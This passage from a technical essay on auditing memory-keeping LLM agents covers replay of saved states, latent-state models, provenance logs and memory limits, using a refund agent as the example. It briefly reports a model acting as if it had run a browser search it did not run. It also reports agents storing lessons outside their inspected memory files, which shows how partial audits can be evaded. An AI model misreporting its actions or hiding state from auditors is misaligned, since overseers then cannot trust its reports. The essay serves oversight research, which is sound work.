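| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |

Every agent did worse with inherited work than from a clean start, and clean-start results poorly predicted which agent would do best with inherited work. On code repositories, Gemini-3.8-Flash ranked first from a clean start but third with inherited work. The agents tended to accept the work they inherited. In 59% to 88% of failed attempts on repositories, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the same agents passed most of those tests from a clean start.

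These results measure capability, not safety. The researchers also kept only states where the earlier agent had failed, so ordinary handovers may be easier.

A saved state has to include everything the agent's later behavior depends on. *SWE-Residual* restored the earlier agent's file changes for repositories, and for whole machines it replayed the agent's commands and saved the result, including running programs. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes a task that depends on a database outside the code repository, which a record of code changes would miss. A saved state for the refund agent would need to include the conversation, the memory store and the order database.

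Real conversations can also supply starting states. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a newer model write the next response. They measured how often the new model misbehaved and compared this with its behavior after release. The study analyzed about 1.3 million conversations.

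The method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time when a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common. For disallowed content alone, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. Its worst error was for a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

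The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and the real environment. Williams and colleagues mostly blame a technical mismatch they have since fixed, but they consider tool state a harder problem. In a separate test on coding sessions, they used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. When this simulator had the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, another model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones.

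Saved conversations also look less like tests. A language model classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real conversations, and the replayed conversations were much closer to the real ones. But the method generates only one new response per conversation, so it can't show what would happen if a new model wrote its own notes for several weeks and then acted on them.

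### What to vary

An auditor should vary four conditions, preferably in a way that separates their effects.

| Condition | Settings to compare | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | Empty, typical, outdated and misleading stores | Requests and tool state |
| Session length | Early in a session, late, and after the harness summarizes the context | Request, memory store and tool state |
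| Tool state | Records that agree with the agent's notes, and records that have changed since | Request and memory store |
| Order of tasks | The same earlier tasks in several orders | Set of tasks and final request |

*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) isolates the effect of memory. In one scenario, the calendar always lists Room B as the correct room, while the agent's stored memory varies across four conditions, including no memory and an outdated entry. Any difference in the agent's choice must come from the memory or from chance.

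Tool state matters because a note that was once correct may no longer be correct. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) tests agents in simulated environments and checks the resulting records for harm. Agents that always acted without checking had a harm rate of 69%, compared with 28% for those that checked everything first. *Momento* (2026) likewise found that service agents tested across several sessions relied too much on past conversations instead of checking the user's current situation.

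The auditor must also decide whether the tests may change the memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used read-only copies so that one test could not affect the next. Read-only copies are better for measuring the effect of a particular memory store. *MemEvoBench* (2026) instead adds each of the agent's responses to its memory over three rounds, which can reveal errors that compound. An audit of a deployed agent needs both kinds of test.

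The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. Four conditions with five settings each give 625 combinations, and running each one 300 times would take 187,500 runs. A well-chosen set of 25 combinations can include every pair of settings from different conditions, which takes only 7,500 runs. This would find a failure that occurs only with an outdated note and a long session, but could miss one that also requires a particular order of tasks.

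### What the report may claim

If the refund agent passes all 7,500 runs, the auditor could report that the agent made no unconfirmed refunds in 25 listed combinations of conditions, with 300 runs each. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unconfirmed refunds is about 1% for any one combination chosen in advance, or about 2% for all 25 at once. The report should also give the largest memory store and the longest session tested, since the result doesn't cover anything beyond them.

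The auditor could not claim that the agent never makes unconfirmed refunds. To estimate how often it makes them in deployment, the auditor would also need to know how common each condition is. Suppose the agent fails in 0.1% of sessions with an ordinary memory store and 20% of those with an outdated one. If one session in ten has an outdated store, the overall failure rate is 2.1%, but an audit that tested equal numbers of both would find about 10%.

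A single average can hide serious problems. In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) tested five small models on scripted tasks covering different memory failures. The smallest model followed an earlier restriction in all 24 tasks of that type but passed only one of 24 tests for leaking information between users or contexts. The standard scoring counts a refusal as a failure, so some of the 23 failures may have been refusals rather than leaks. The auditor should therefore report each type of failure separately and explain how the test scores refusals.

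The report should also give the scoring method's error rate. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a language model to identify violations caused by memory. When a human reviewer checked 855 pairs of responses, the model had flagged all 81 violations that the reviewer confirmed, but also 80 that the reviewer rejected. They therefore consider their violation rates upper bounds.

### What access to internals changes

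One reply to these worst-case numbers is that few auditors need to treat an agent as a complete black box. An auditor who can set the agent's hidden state before a test and read it afterward does not need to search for input sequences that reach it. For a deterministic machine with twenty states and ten inputs, 200 tests would cover every combination of state and input. Without that access, allowing for ten of those states to be hidden introduced a factor of 10¹¹ in the worst case. Running each of the 200 tests 300 times would still take only 60,000 runs.

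Real memory is harder to cover because it contains text, and nobody can test every possible note. Access to the harness code still helps because an auditor can see where the agent can keep information between steps, and could use this to rule out a separate step counter. But the language model can also respond to the length of the conversation, so the audit would need long sessions even with full access to the code.

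An audit can benefit from access to just the relevant memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues propose a monitor of retrieved memories that needs no access to the model's weights or reasoning. It identified 97.0% of violations in their medical scenario and 98.4% in their university scenario. About half of its warnings were false alarms, so it is more useful for choosing cases to investigate than for measuring a failure rate.

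Williams and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy outside auditors lose when they have less access. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44 when it was based on public conversations, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but that difference could be due to chance. These results come from ordinary chats, and access to reasoning may matter more for agents that keep private notes.

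An auditor with partial access can also become falsely confident by inspecting the wrong place. The OpenClaw agents that saved lessons in log files and Python code would have passed an inspection of their designated memory files. If an agent can edit its own files, the auditor therefore needs a copy of everything the agent can write to and later read.

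## Do models with a latent state predict long runs better?

An analyst who can't inspect an agent's memory can still include an unknown state in the model and infer it from the agent's visible steps. Such latent-state models forecast long runs much better than Markov chains when the hidden state has only a few values and leaves signs in the traces. Researchers have strong evidence of such states in the decisions of mice, but so far only weak evidence in the answers of language models.

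### How the inference works

The standard latent-state model is the hidden Markov model. Its latent state moves from step to step as a Markov chain, and each observation depends only on the latent state at that step. The model keeps a belief *b*(*i*), which is the probability that the current state is *i* given all earlier observations. After a new observation *o*, the belief about the next state is

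*b*′(*j*) = Σᵢ *b*(*i*) P(*o* | *i*) P(*j* | *i*) / Σᵢ *b*(*i*) P(*o* | *i*)

The formula first weights each possible state by how well it predicted the observation, then allows for the chance that the state changes before the next step. Statisticians call this filtering.

Suppose the refund agent pays 90% of claims when its note reads "approved" and 10% when it reads "refused", and the note has a 10% chance of switching to the other value after each claim. The model's only input is the agent's decisions, and it initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to "approved".

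1. The agent pays the first claim. The belief in "approved" rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The note may switch before the second claim, which lowers the belief to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The chance that the agent pays the second claim is therefore 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.
2. The agent declines the second claim. The belief falls to 0.082/(0.082 + 0.162) = 0.336, and the possible switch brings it back up to 0.369. The chance that the agent pays the third claim is 0.395.

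A first-order chain that also includes the lookup and payment check would forecast 0.5 both times. The difference is larger for whole runs. The true probability that the agent pays every claim is 0.304 for a run of three and 0.070 for a run of ten. The latent-state model gives exactly these values, while the chain gives 0.125 and 0.001. A model with two latent risk levels would also give the correct forecast in the earlier 1,000-step example.

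These forecasts are exact because the model has the right structure and the true probabilities. An analyst with only traces has to estimate the probabilities and choose the number of states. The usual fitting method starts with a guess at the probabilities, infers the likely states, re-estimates the probabilities from them, and repeats. Depending on the starting guess, it can settle on poor estimates.

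### Hundreds of tasks in one conversation

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) fitted hidden Markov models to the successes and failures of two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each language model was given a long series of benchmark tasks in one continuous conversation, with all the earlier tasks and answers in the context. The reasoning conversation contained yes-or-no questions followed by reading comprehension, and a separate coding conversation contained data-science problems followed by general Python problems.

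Each conversation has its own latent state, which affects the chance of success on both kinds of task. To choose the number of states, the researchers fitted the model to the first 70% of tasks and scored its predictions for the remaining 30%. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual results, so a score closer to zero is better. The table gives the score with one state and how much it changed with more states, where a positive change is an improvement.

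| Conversation | Score with one state | Change with two | Change with three | Change with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.43 | +0.199 | +0.212 | +0.215 |
| Claude, coding | −21.54 | −1.581 | −1.508 | −1.411 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.20 | −0.171 | −0.176 | −0.166 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.63 | +0.229 | +0.270 | +0.292 |

A model with one state treats the tasks as independent. The researchers used one state for Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning, where that scored best. They used three states for the other two cases because a fourth added little.

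Claude's three reasoning states had success rates of 0.950, 0.162 and 0.660. The probabilities of staying in the same state for the next task were 0.978, 0.939 and 0.952, so the states would last about 45, 16 and 21 tasks on average.

To forecast a run, the model calculates the chance *R*ₛ(*n*) of *n* successes in a row starting from state *s*. Let θₛ be the success rate in that state:

*R*ₛ(*n*) = θₛ Σⱼ P(*j* | *s*) *R*ⱼ(*n* − 1)

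The chance of success on one task is θₛ. With Claude's published rates, the chance of 20 successes in a row is about 24% from the best state, under 2% from the middle one and under 0.1% from the worst. If the states are real, knowing which one a conversation is in would matter a great deal for predicting long runs.

The paper combines reasoning and coding into one forecast for each language model, with more weight on reasoning. The predicted chances of completing 20 tasks in a row were 0.130 and 0.146. These are averages over separate reasoning and coding conversations, so they don't apply to a conversation that mixes the two.

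### How strong is the evidence for three states?

The improvements in the predictive score are small. For Claude's reasoning, going from one state to three raised the score by 0.21, which means the three-state model gave the unseen results a probability 24% higher than the single-state model did. For GPT-5.2's coding, the probability was 31% higher. The largest changes in the table are decreases. For Claude's coding, the single-state model gave the results 4.5 times the probability that the three-state model did.

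Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues put more emphasis on the width of the intervals around their reliability estimates. For Claude's reasoning, the hidden Markov model gives a wider interval than a model that treats tasks as independent, and they suggest that ignoring dependence may lead to overconfidence. That is true in general, but two of the paper's own tests show that a wide interval isn't evidence of dependence.

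In one test, the researchers shuffled the recorded results, which removes any dependence between neighboring tasks. If that dependence had caused the wide interval, shuffling should have narrowed it. The 95% interval for Claude's reasoning was 0.218 wide in the original order and 0.228 after a full shuffle.

The other test used synthetic data. When the tasks were independent, the hidden Markov model's interval was 0.146 wide, compared with 0.026 for the model that assumes independence. When the tasks were dependent, the widths were 0.162 and 0.024. The hidden Markov model gives a wide interval whether or not the tasks are independent, probably because it has more quantities to estimate from the same data.

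The synthetic test also shows that the predictive score can detect strong dependence. On the dependent data, the hidden Markov model scored −716.73 and the independent model −737.65. That is a 2.8% improvement in the total score, compared with 0.3% for Claude's reasoning.

Even if the small improvement on real tasks is genuine, it may have nothing to do with the conversation. Benchmarks often place similar problems next to each other. The paper prints the first three tasks of a coding conversation, and the second and third both involve connected regions in an image. If one is hard for a language model, the other may well be too, so failures would cluster even if the model had no memory of earlier tasks.

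Task difficulty alone can predict a lot about whether an agent will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a coding task. It had an AUROC of 0.841 and did about as well as predictors that use the agent's steps.

Giving each task to the language model in a fresh conversation would separate the two explanations. If the same tasks still fail, the cause is difficulty, and if they mostly succeed, the cause is the earlier conversation. The paper reports no such comparison. Its shuffling test reordered the recorded results without rerunning the tasks, so it can't show how the language model would have done in a different order. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept and warn that it isn't direct evidence that accumulated context affects reliability in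 real use.

The 20-task forecasts are also untested, because the paper doesn't compare them with how often 20 tasks in a row succeeded. For Claude, a much simpler forecast gives a similar number. Its estimated success rate on the next reasoning task is about 0.893, and 0.893²⁰ is about 0.10. For GPT-5.2, reasoning has a single state and most of the weight, so the forecast probably comes mainly from assuming that tasks are independent.

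Claude's fitted states also conflict with its estimated success rate. Over a very long conversation, the published transition probabilities would put Claude in the best state half the time, and it would succeed on 69% of tasks. Yet the estimate for the next task stays near 89% even after a full shuffle, when it should be close to the overall success rate. This may be because very few tasks fell into the two weaker states, so the model had little data on how long those states last. Forecasts for long conversations would depend heavily on those durations.

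### Stronger evidence from mice

*Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of model with much better evidence. In the main experiment, 37 mice saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to indicate the side, earning water for correct answers. Mice make mistakes even when the pattern is easy to see. The traditional explanation is that they have brief lapses, each independent of the last, much as a Markov chain treats each of the refund agent's decisions as a separate coin toss.

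In the latent-state model, each state is a different rule for choosing a side, based on how visible the pattern is, any preference for one side, and what happened on the previous trial. When the model was fitted with three states, the mouse mostly followed the pattern in one, favored the left in another, and favored the right in the third.

The three-state model predicted unseen choices better than both simpler models for all 37 mice. For one example mouse, it improved on the single-state model by 0.13 bits per trial. Over 900 unseen trials, the choices were therefore about 10³⁵ times as likely under the three-state model, compared with 1.24 times for Claude's reasoning. Yet the fitted states were about equally persistent in the two studies, with probabilities of remaining in the same state between 0.94 and 0.98. A persistent fitted state alone is therefore not good evidence that the state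 exists.

The experiment also gave evidence against three other explanations. In the trials that Ashwood and colleagues analyzed, each pattern appeared on a random side, and the model accounted for how visible it was, so runs of hard trials can't easily explain runs of errors. Most sessions (83%) included at least one switch between states, so the states weren't just good and bad days. The three-state model also predicted better than one in which the mouse's strategy drifts gradually.

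The best check used the mice's response times, which were left out of the model. In every mouse, response times differed between the state in which it followed the pattern and the other two states. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* also links mice's performance states to bodily signs. An analyst could similarly check whether an agent's inferred state matches something left out of the model, such as the contents of the agent's memory store.

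The mice often chose the same side several times in a row. Ashwood and colleagues also found that the three-state model reproduced the lengths of these streaks better than the traditional model did. Reproducing streak lengths is closer to what an operator needs than accuracy on the next choice. But the streaks all occurred within ordinary sessions, so the test doesn't show that the model could forecast much longer streaks.

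Fixed transition probabilities may also fail when the environment changes. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* studied mice in a task where the pattern appeared more often on one side for a while. During those periods, the mice made more use of strategies that favored that side. The researchers therefore let the transition probabilities depend on recent events. A refund agent might change state more often during a wave of fraudulent claims than in the weeks when an analyst collected its traces.

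### Other ways to summarize the past

A hidden Markov model assumes a particular number of latent states. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* starts from the visible sequence instead. It puts two histories in the same group, called a causal state, if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The paper proves that causal states predict as well as the complete history, and that no other grouping that predicts equally well needs less memory. The causal states form a kind of Markov chain.

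In the long run, the even process has two causal states, while the refund agent that pays 90% or 10% of claims has infinitely many. The definition of causal states also assumes that the process doesn't change over time and that its exact probabilities are known. With a finite log, an analyst must decide which histories have similar enough futures to merge, as *ATLAS* does when it infers latent states from agents' traces.

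Littman and Sutton (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed describing the state by predictions about a few tests. A test is a sequence of actions and the observations that might follow, such as submitting a claim and receiving a payment. For the refund agent with a fixed note and payment rates of 90% and 10%, the chance *p* that it pays the next claim is enough. The chance that it pays the next three is then

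0.91*p* − 0.09

After one payment, *p* is 0.82, so the chance of three more is 0.656. The formula does not include the note, and an analyst could in principle estimate the formula from decisions alone.

Littman and Sutton proved that this approach never needs more predictions than the smallest equivalent latent-state model has states. It can also represent some processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can reproduce. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) describe one for which three predictions are enough. They explain that the formulas for updating the predictions may contain negative numbers, like the −0.09 above, while a hidden Markov model has only probabilities.

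Predictive models are also useful for audits because they separate what someone does to the agent from what the agent does in response. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) stresses that the actions in a test are interventions. The data therefore have to include those actions. If no customer in the log ever submitted three claims in a row, the log can't directly show how the agent would respond to that. The analyst also has to find a small set of tests that determines all the others. A poor estimate can produce "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

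### Learning a latent-state model without guessing

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, give an algorithm that avoids the guesswork in the usual fitting method. It counts how often single observations, pairs and triples occur at the start of many runs, then uses a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, to find the few combinations of past observations that help predict the next one. From these it builds a model that can update its state and give the probability of any sequence. Building the model doesn't require estimating the original transition table.

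The method's guarantee holds only if observations distinguish the latent states well enough. The refund agent's observations don't when a lookup and a payment check separate its decisions. Three consecutive labels then contain at most one decision, so triples can't be used to tell whether one payment makes the next more likely. The analyst would have to use longer sequences or remove the routine steps from the log. With only the decisions left, triples would be enough.

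The guarantee also shows why a latent-state model may be better for monitoring than for long forecasts. For a given accuracy on the probabilities of whole sequences, the number of runs the guarantee requires grows with at least the square of the sequence length. Going from 20 steps to 1,000 would require at least 2,500 times as many runs. But under one further condition, the average error in predicting the next step stays below a fixed limit however long the run is, because each new observation helps correct the model's estimate of the hidden state. These corrections are available to a monitor that keeps watching the agent, but not to someone forecasting 1,000 steps in advance.

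### Stacks and neural networks

A hidden Markov model has finitely many states, which limits how much it can store. Suppose customers can interrupt one request with another, and the agent has to return to the unfinished requests in reverse order. If there is no limit on the number of interruptions, no finite set of states can keep track of them all. A pushdown automaton can, because it adds a stack, a list where the latest item comes off first. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that one restricted type of agent is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, while the unrestricted type can carry out any computation a computer can. This result is about what such agents can compute and doesn't show how to learn a stack from logs. If real conversations never go more than three interruptions deep, a larger finite model would be enough.

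Neural networks can learn to track a latent state without anyone specifying it. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight language models long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They could read the correct belief about the latent state from the language models' internal activity with good accuracy. Altering the part of that activity that represented the belief changed the predictions accordingly, which is evidence that the language models were using the belief.

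The predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. By then, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a Markov model of order three to five, although its internal activity contained enough information to do better. The smallest model did no better than a first-order Markov model on 10 of the 40 processes. Balcells and colleagues had chosen processes that language models predict well, so results on other processes could be worse.

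An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025), found that language models were also competitive with experts' models on real animal decision-making data. For agents, the amount of data is a bigger obstacle. A task usually takes tens to hundreds of steps, so an analyst would have to join many runs to get 10,000 labels. The network would also have to learn which parts of the hidden state persist from one run to the next.

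It would also be hard to explain a network's forecast. Balcells and colleagues could find the beliefs inside the language models because they knew the true beliefs and could search for a match. Nobody knows the true beliefs for a real agent. On SWE-agent's traces, a neural network predicted the next step much better than the small state machine, but that alone doesn't show whether the network inferred a hidden state or just used more of the visible past.

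### Why long forecasts can still fail

A latent-state model can learn only about states that affected the traces, and a rare faulty note may not have affected any of them. Choosing the number of states by predictive score would not help, because a state that never occurs in the data can't improve the score. The problem is worse for the refund agent that loses its 500-dollar limit after step 150, because no number of shorter runs would contain the change.

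An agent's memory may also keep growing. Suppose the refund agent keeps a record of all its decisions and tends to repeat what it has done most often. It pays the next claim with probability

(payments so far + 1) / (claims so far + 2)

The first claim has a 1/2 chance of payment, and after three payments the chance is 4/5. The probability that the agent pays *n* claims in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). The table compares this with a latent-state model in which each run has a fixed payment rate of 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6, all equally likely.

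| Claims, all paid | True probability | Three-state model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.236 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.000000004 |

The model's forecast is nearly right for runs of three claims, but it is about a fifth of the true value for runs of 20 and practically zero for runs of 100. Adding states would delay this error, but if every state has some chance of a refusal, the forecast eventually falls exponentially, while the true probability falls much more slowly. An analyst who tested the model only on short runs would see little sign of the error.

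A model can forecast perfectly and still be wrong about how the agent works. Suppose a second agent keeps no record of its decisions and instead follows a fixed note that sets its payment rate for the whole run, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. This agent produces every sequence of payments and refusals with exactly the same probability as the agent that learns from its own record, so no log of decisions, however large, could distinguish them.

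The difference matters when the shop tries to change the agent's behavior. Suppose each agent has just paid three claims, and the shop then erases any record the agents keep of past decisions. The first agent's chance of paying the next claim drops from 4/5 to 1/2. The second keeps no such record, so its chance stays at 4/5.

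## Would recording or limiting the agent's state solve the problem?

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that a language model with a limited context is exactly a Markov chain if its state is the whole context. In principle, then, trace-based models fail only because analysts choose states that are too small, but the exact chain is far too large to learn. In practice, analysts can add selected history to the state, record more of what the agent carries, or limit what it can carry. Each of these remedies covers only some kinds of hidden state.

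### The whole context as the state

The proof relies on the fact that a language model's next token depends only on the text in its context. Each new token is added to the end of that text, and once the context is full, the oldest token drops out. With two possible tokens and a context length of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts. Zekri and colleagues trained a small model of this size and wrote out its complete transition table.

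With 100,000 possible tokens and a context of one million tokens, there are 100,000^1,000,000 full contexts, or 10^5,000,000. Even for GPT-3, a 2020 model with a much shorter context, the table has about 10^9,632 nonzero entries, while its training data contained only 5 × 10^11 tokens.

Any log would omit almost all of these states, so nearly every row of the table would be empty. Nearly all the states in the log would appear only once. No state repeats within a run, because the context grows at every step until it fills up or the harness shortens it, and two runs share states only until the first word that differs between them. A row with one observation would give whatever happened next a probability of 1. The table would therefore reproduce the log perfectly but could not predict what would happen with a new customer.

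The same paper proves that the starting text's influence on the chain eventually fades, but the result guarantees nothing about runs of any realistic length. The proven rate depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in as many steps as the context has tokens. There are 10^5,000,000 full contexts, so that probability is at most 10^−5,000,000.

### What a complete context log leaves out

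The theorem covers a language model writing on its own. In an agent, tools and customers supply part of the text, so the next context also depends on things outside the current one. A log of every context would include the order database's past results and the memory entries the agent retrieved, but not the database's next result or the rest of the memory index the agent will search later. If the provider updates the model under the same name, identical contexts can lead to different behavior. And if the provider encrypts the model's reasoning, as OpenAI does in Codex, whoever holds the log can't read that part of the context.

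State can also remain on the server that runs the language model. The server saves intermediate results, which should match the text in the current request. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the server kept results from a branch of the conversation that the harness had abandoned. Those results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request didn't contain the abandoned text. Rebuilding the saved results fixed every case. According to the paper, the problem would probably occur mainly where a server keeps one session open across the abandoned branch.

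Ordinary logs contain much less than the full context. The same paper cites an attempt to check existing agent logs against rules that depend on earlier events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could do little more than flag risky types of action.

### Adding chosen history to the state

An analyst who knows which past events matter can add only those to the state. In ProbGuard, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues do this for traffic laws that require a response within *K* steps of some event. Their monitor runs a counter alongside the Markov chain:

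1. The counter is idle until the triggering event, when it moves to wait(*K*).
2. Each step without the response lowers the number by one.
3. The response returns the counter to idle.
4. If another step passes without the response when the counter is at wait(0), it moves to a permanent violation state.

One law requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds once the light is green and the road is clear. The simulator takes a step every tenth of a second, so *K* is 100. (Taken literally, the published rules accept a response one step late, which hardly matters here.)

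The counter has *K* + 3 states. With four labels and *K* = 100, the combined model has at most 412 states, while a Markov model of order 100 would have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ rows. The counter also needs no extra data, because it follows fixed rules and the transition probabilities still come from the original chain.

Reusing those probabilities assumes that the agent behaves the same however much time is left. Suppose that whenever a customer asks for a person, the refund agent does two lookups and then hands over the conversation. In the fitted chain, a lookup leads to another lookup half the time and to a handover half the time. If the rule sets *K* = 2, a violation requires three lookups in a row. The combined model therefore gives a violation a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though the agent never breaks the rule.

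The analyst can correct the forecast by counting transitions separately for each value of the counter. A lookup at wait(1) always leads to another lookup, and a lookup at wait(0) always leads to a handover. However, the analyst then needs enough data to fill a row for every combination of label and counter value.

Other kinds of history can add fewer states to the model. Recording whether a customer has consented to marketing takes one yes-or-no variable, which at most doubles the number of states. But ten such variables could multiply it by 1,024, so the analyst still has to choose which to include. Adding a variable works for the payment record that each toggle locks or unlocks, because one variable can track whether the number of toggles is odd or even, but it can't recover a note that nobody logged.

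### Recording what influenced the agent

More detailed records can bring such notes into the data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works relevant to tracing how an agent reached a result. It represents a run as a provenance graph, in which nodes are pieces of content, such as a memory entry or a tool result, or events, such as a tool call, and links show how they are related.

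Suppose the refund agent retrieves a note that a customer's refund requests need no checking, and then issues a refund. The harness can log that the agent read the note and later called the refund tool, but even a log of every token wouldn't show that the note caused the refund. The agent's own explanation wouldn't establish this either, since an agent can cite a source it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. Establishing the cause takes an experiment, such as removing the note and running the step again. The survey therefore advises auditors to log at the level of steps and spend the rest of their budget on replay and on people who judge whether the evidence supports each claim.

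Because agents behave partly at random, one replay is rarely enough. If the agent pays wrongly 40% of the time with the note and 2% without it, 20 replays of each version would produce about eight wrongful payments with the note and probably none or one without it. Testing 50 retrieved entries this way would take 1,000 replays, plus 20 with every entry left in. Removing one entry at a time could still miss a cause if either of two notes is enough to make the agent pay, because removing just one would have no effect.

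*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes writing a record whenever the harness moves state, for example when it saves a memory, summarizes the context or restores an earlier version. Each record identifies the input and output text and includes a hash, a short code computed from the text. It also includes the previous record's hash, so later changes to the log can be detected. The paper tested a version of this system on 240 runs with deliberate faults. The records caught violations that logs of tool calls alone missed, and the checks that needed no language model took microseconds.

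A hash can protect private text, but it is a poor label for a behavioral model because it shows only whether two runs had exactly the same note. Two notes that differ by one word have unrelated hashes, so the analyst can't tell whether they have the same effect. Recording the full text makes that comparison possible, but free-text notes rarely recur, so someone still has to decide which ones to group together. A bad grouping makes the model wrong in the same way as a bad choice of labels.

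### Replaying a saved run

Records are more useful if an auditor can rerun part of what the agent did. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then rerun chosen steps with new code and use the recorded results for the others. In one test, an agent had used an order number as the refund amount. The developer replayed the model's original request and ran the refund tool with a new limit to see whether the limit would block the payment.

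The tests gave the right verdict on all six incidents in the paper. Recording a step took 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes. But each agent had only three steps and used simulated responses instead of a language model. A real agent resends its conversation with every model call, so its records could be far larger unless the software stores only the new content.

Chawla and Koul warn that replaying a step is faithful only if its output depends on the recorded input alone. A tool that reads a clock or a database breaks this condition. If the developer reruns an order lookup a week later, the order may be marked as refunded. A faithful replay would also need a saved copy of the database.

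Even a record meant to be complete can leave out part of the agent's state. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) describes a "complete-state journal" for simulated environments, which can reconstruct a run from its starting state and a list of changes. The journal excludes fixed configuration, separate text logs, and the state of the language model and its random-number generator. Replay applies the recorded results without calling the model, so it can check that the record is consistent but can't show what the agent would have done with a different memory.

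Replay records also create a privacy problem, since they may contain customers' messages, passwords and confidential documents. Chronicle removes sensitive values before saving anything. *Securing and Auditing* proposes keeping the full text in a separate encrypted or restricted store. It also points out that conversations must be kept for as long as the memories they produced, or nobody can trace those memories to their source.

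Wang and colleagues also note that a customer may want private details removed from the record, while an auditor wants proof that nobody has changed it. None of the tracing systems they compared is reported to protect its logs against tampering, so an outside auditor has to trust whoever runs the agent.

### What the law will require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Other articles will require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

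These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so it would probably not include an ordinary refund agent.

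Article 12 describes what the logs are for and does not mention an agent's memory, prompts or reasoning, so it is unclear whether a log of tool calls would be enough for an agent that keeps notes. Technical standards may settle this, and the EU postponed the rules partly to give companies time to get those standards. The six-month minimum for keeping logs could also be too short for an agent that acts on older notes.

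### Limiting the agent's memory

A developer can restrict what an agent can remember instead of recording everything it remembers. Koohestani and colleagues divide agents into three classes by the memory they keep between steps, and describe a flight-booking agent for each.

| Lasting memory | What an analyst can verify | What the booking agent can do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of values | The probability of reaching an unsafe state | Collect the destination, date and budget, confirm, and book | Notes that keep growing, and subtasks nested to any depth |
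| A stack | The same kind of probability, using a model with a stack | Pause the booking to check a calendar, then return to it | Rereading old information in any order |
| Unlimited reading and writing | No general method; only limited runs or simplified models | Research a trip at length, with notes that it rereads and revises | General verification |

The paper advises developers to choose the most restricted class that can do the job. Restricting memory doesn't itself make an agent safe, but it lets an analyst calculate how likely a particular failure is. For example, the chance that the first agent books without confirmation may depend only on whether it has a destination, a date, a budget and a confirmation, which are four yes-or-no variables with 16 possible combinations.

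Under the paper's exactness condition, two situations may share a label in the model only if the same moves are possible from both. This ensures a correct list of possible traces, but not correct probabilities. Suppose the agent pays 90% of claims under one note and 10% under another. It can pay or not pay under either note, so the two situations can share a label, although no single payment probability fits both. To get the probabilities right, the analyst has to label the situations separately or show that they meet Kemeny and Snell's condition for merging states.

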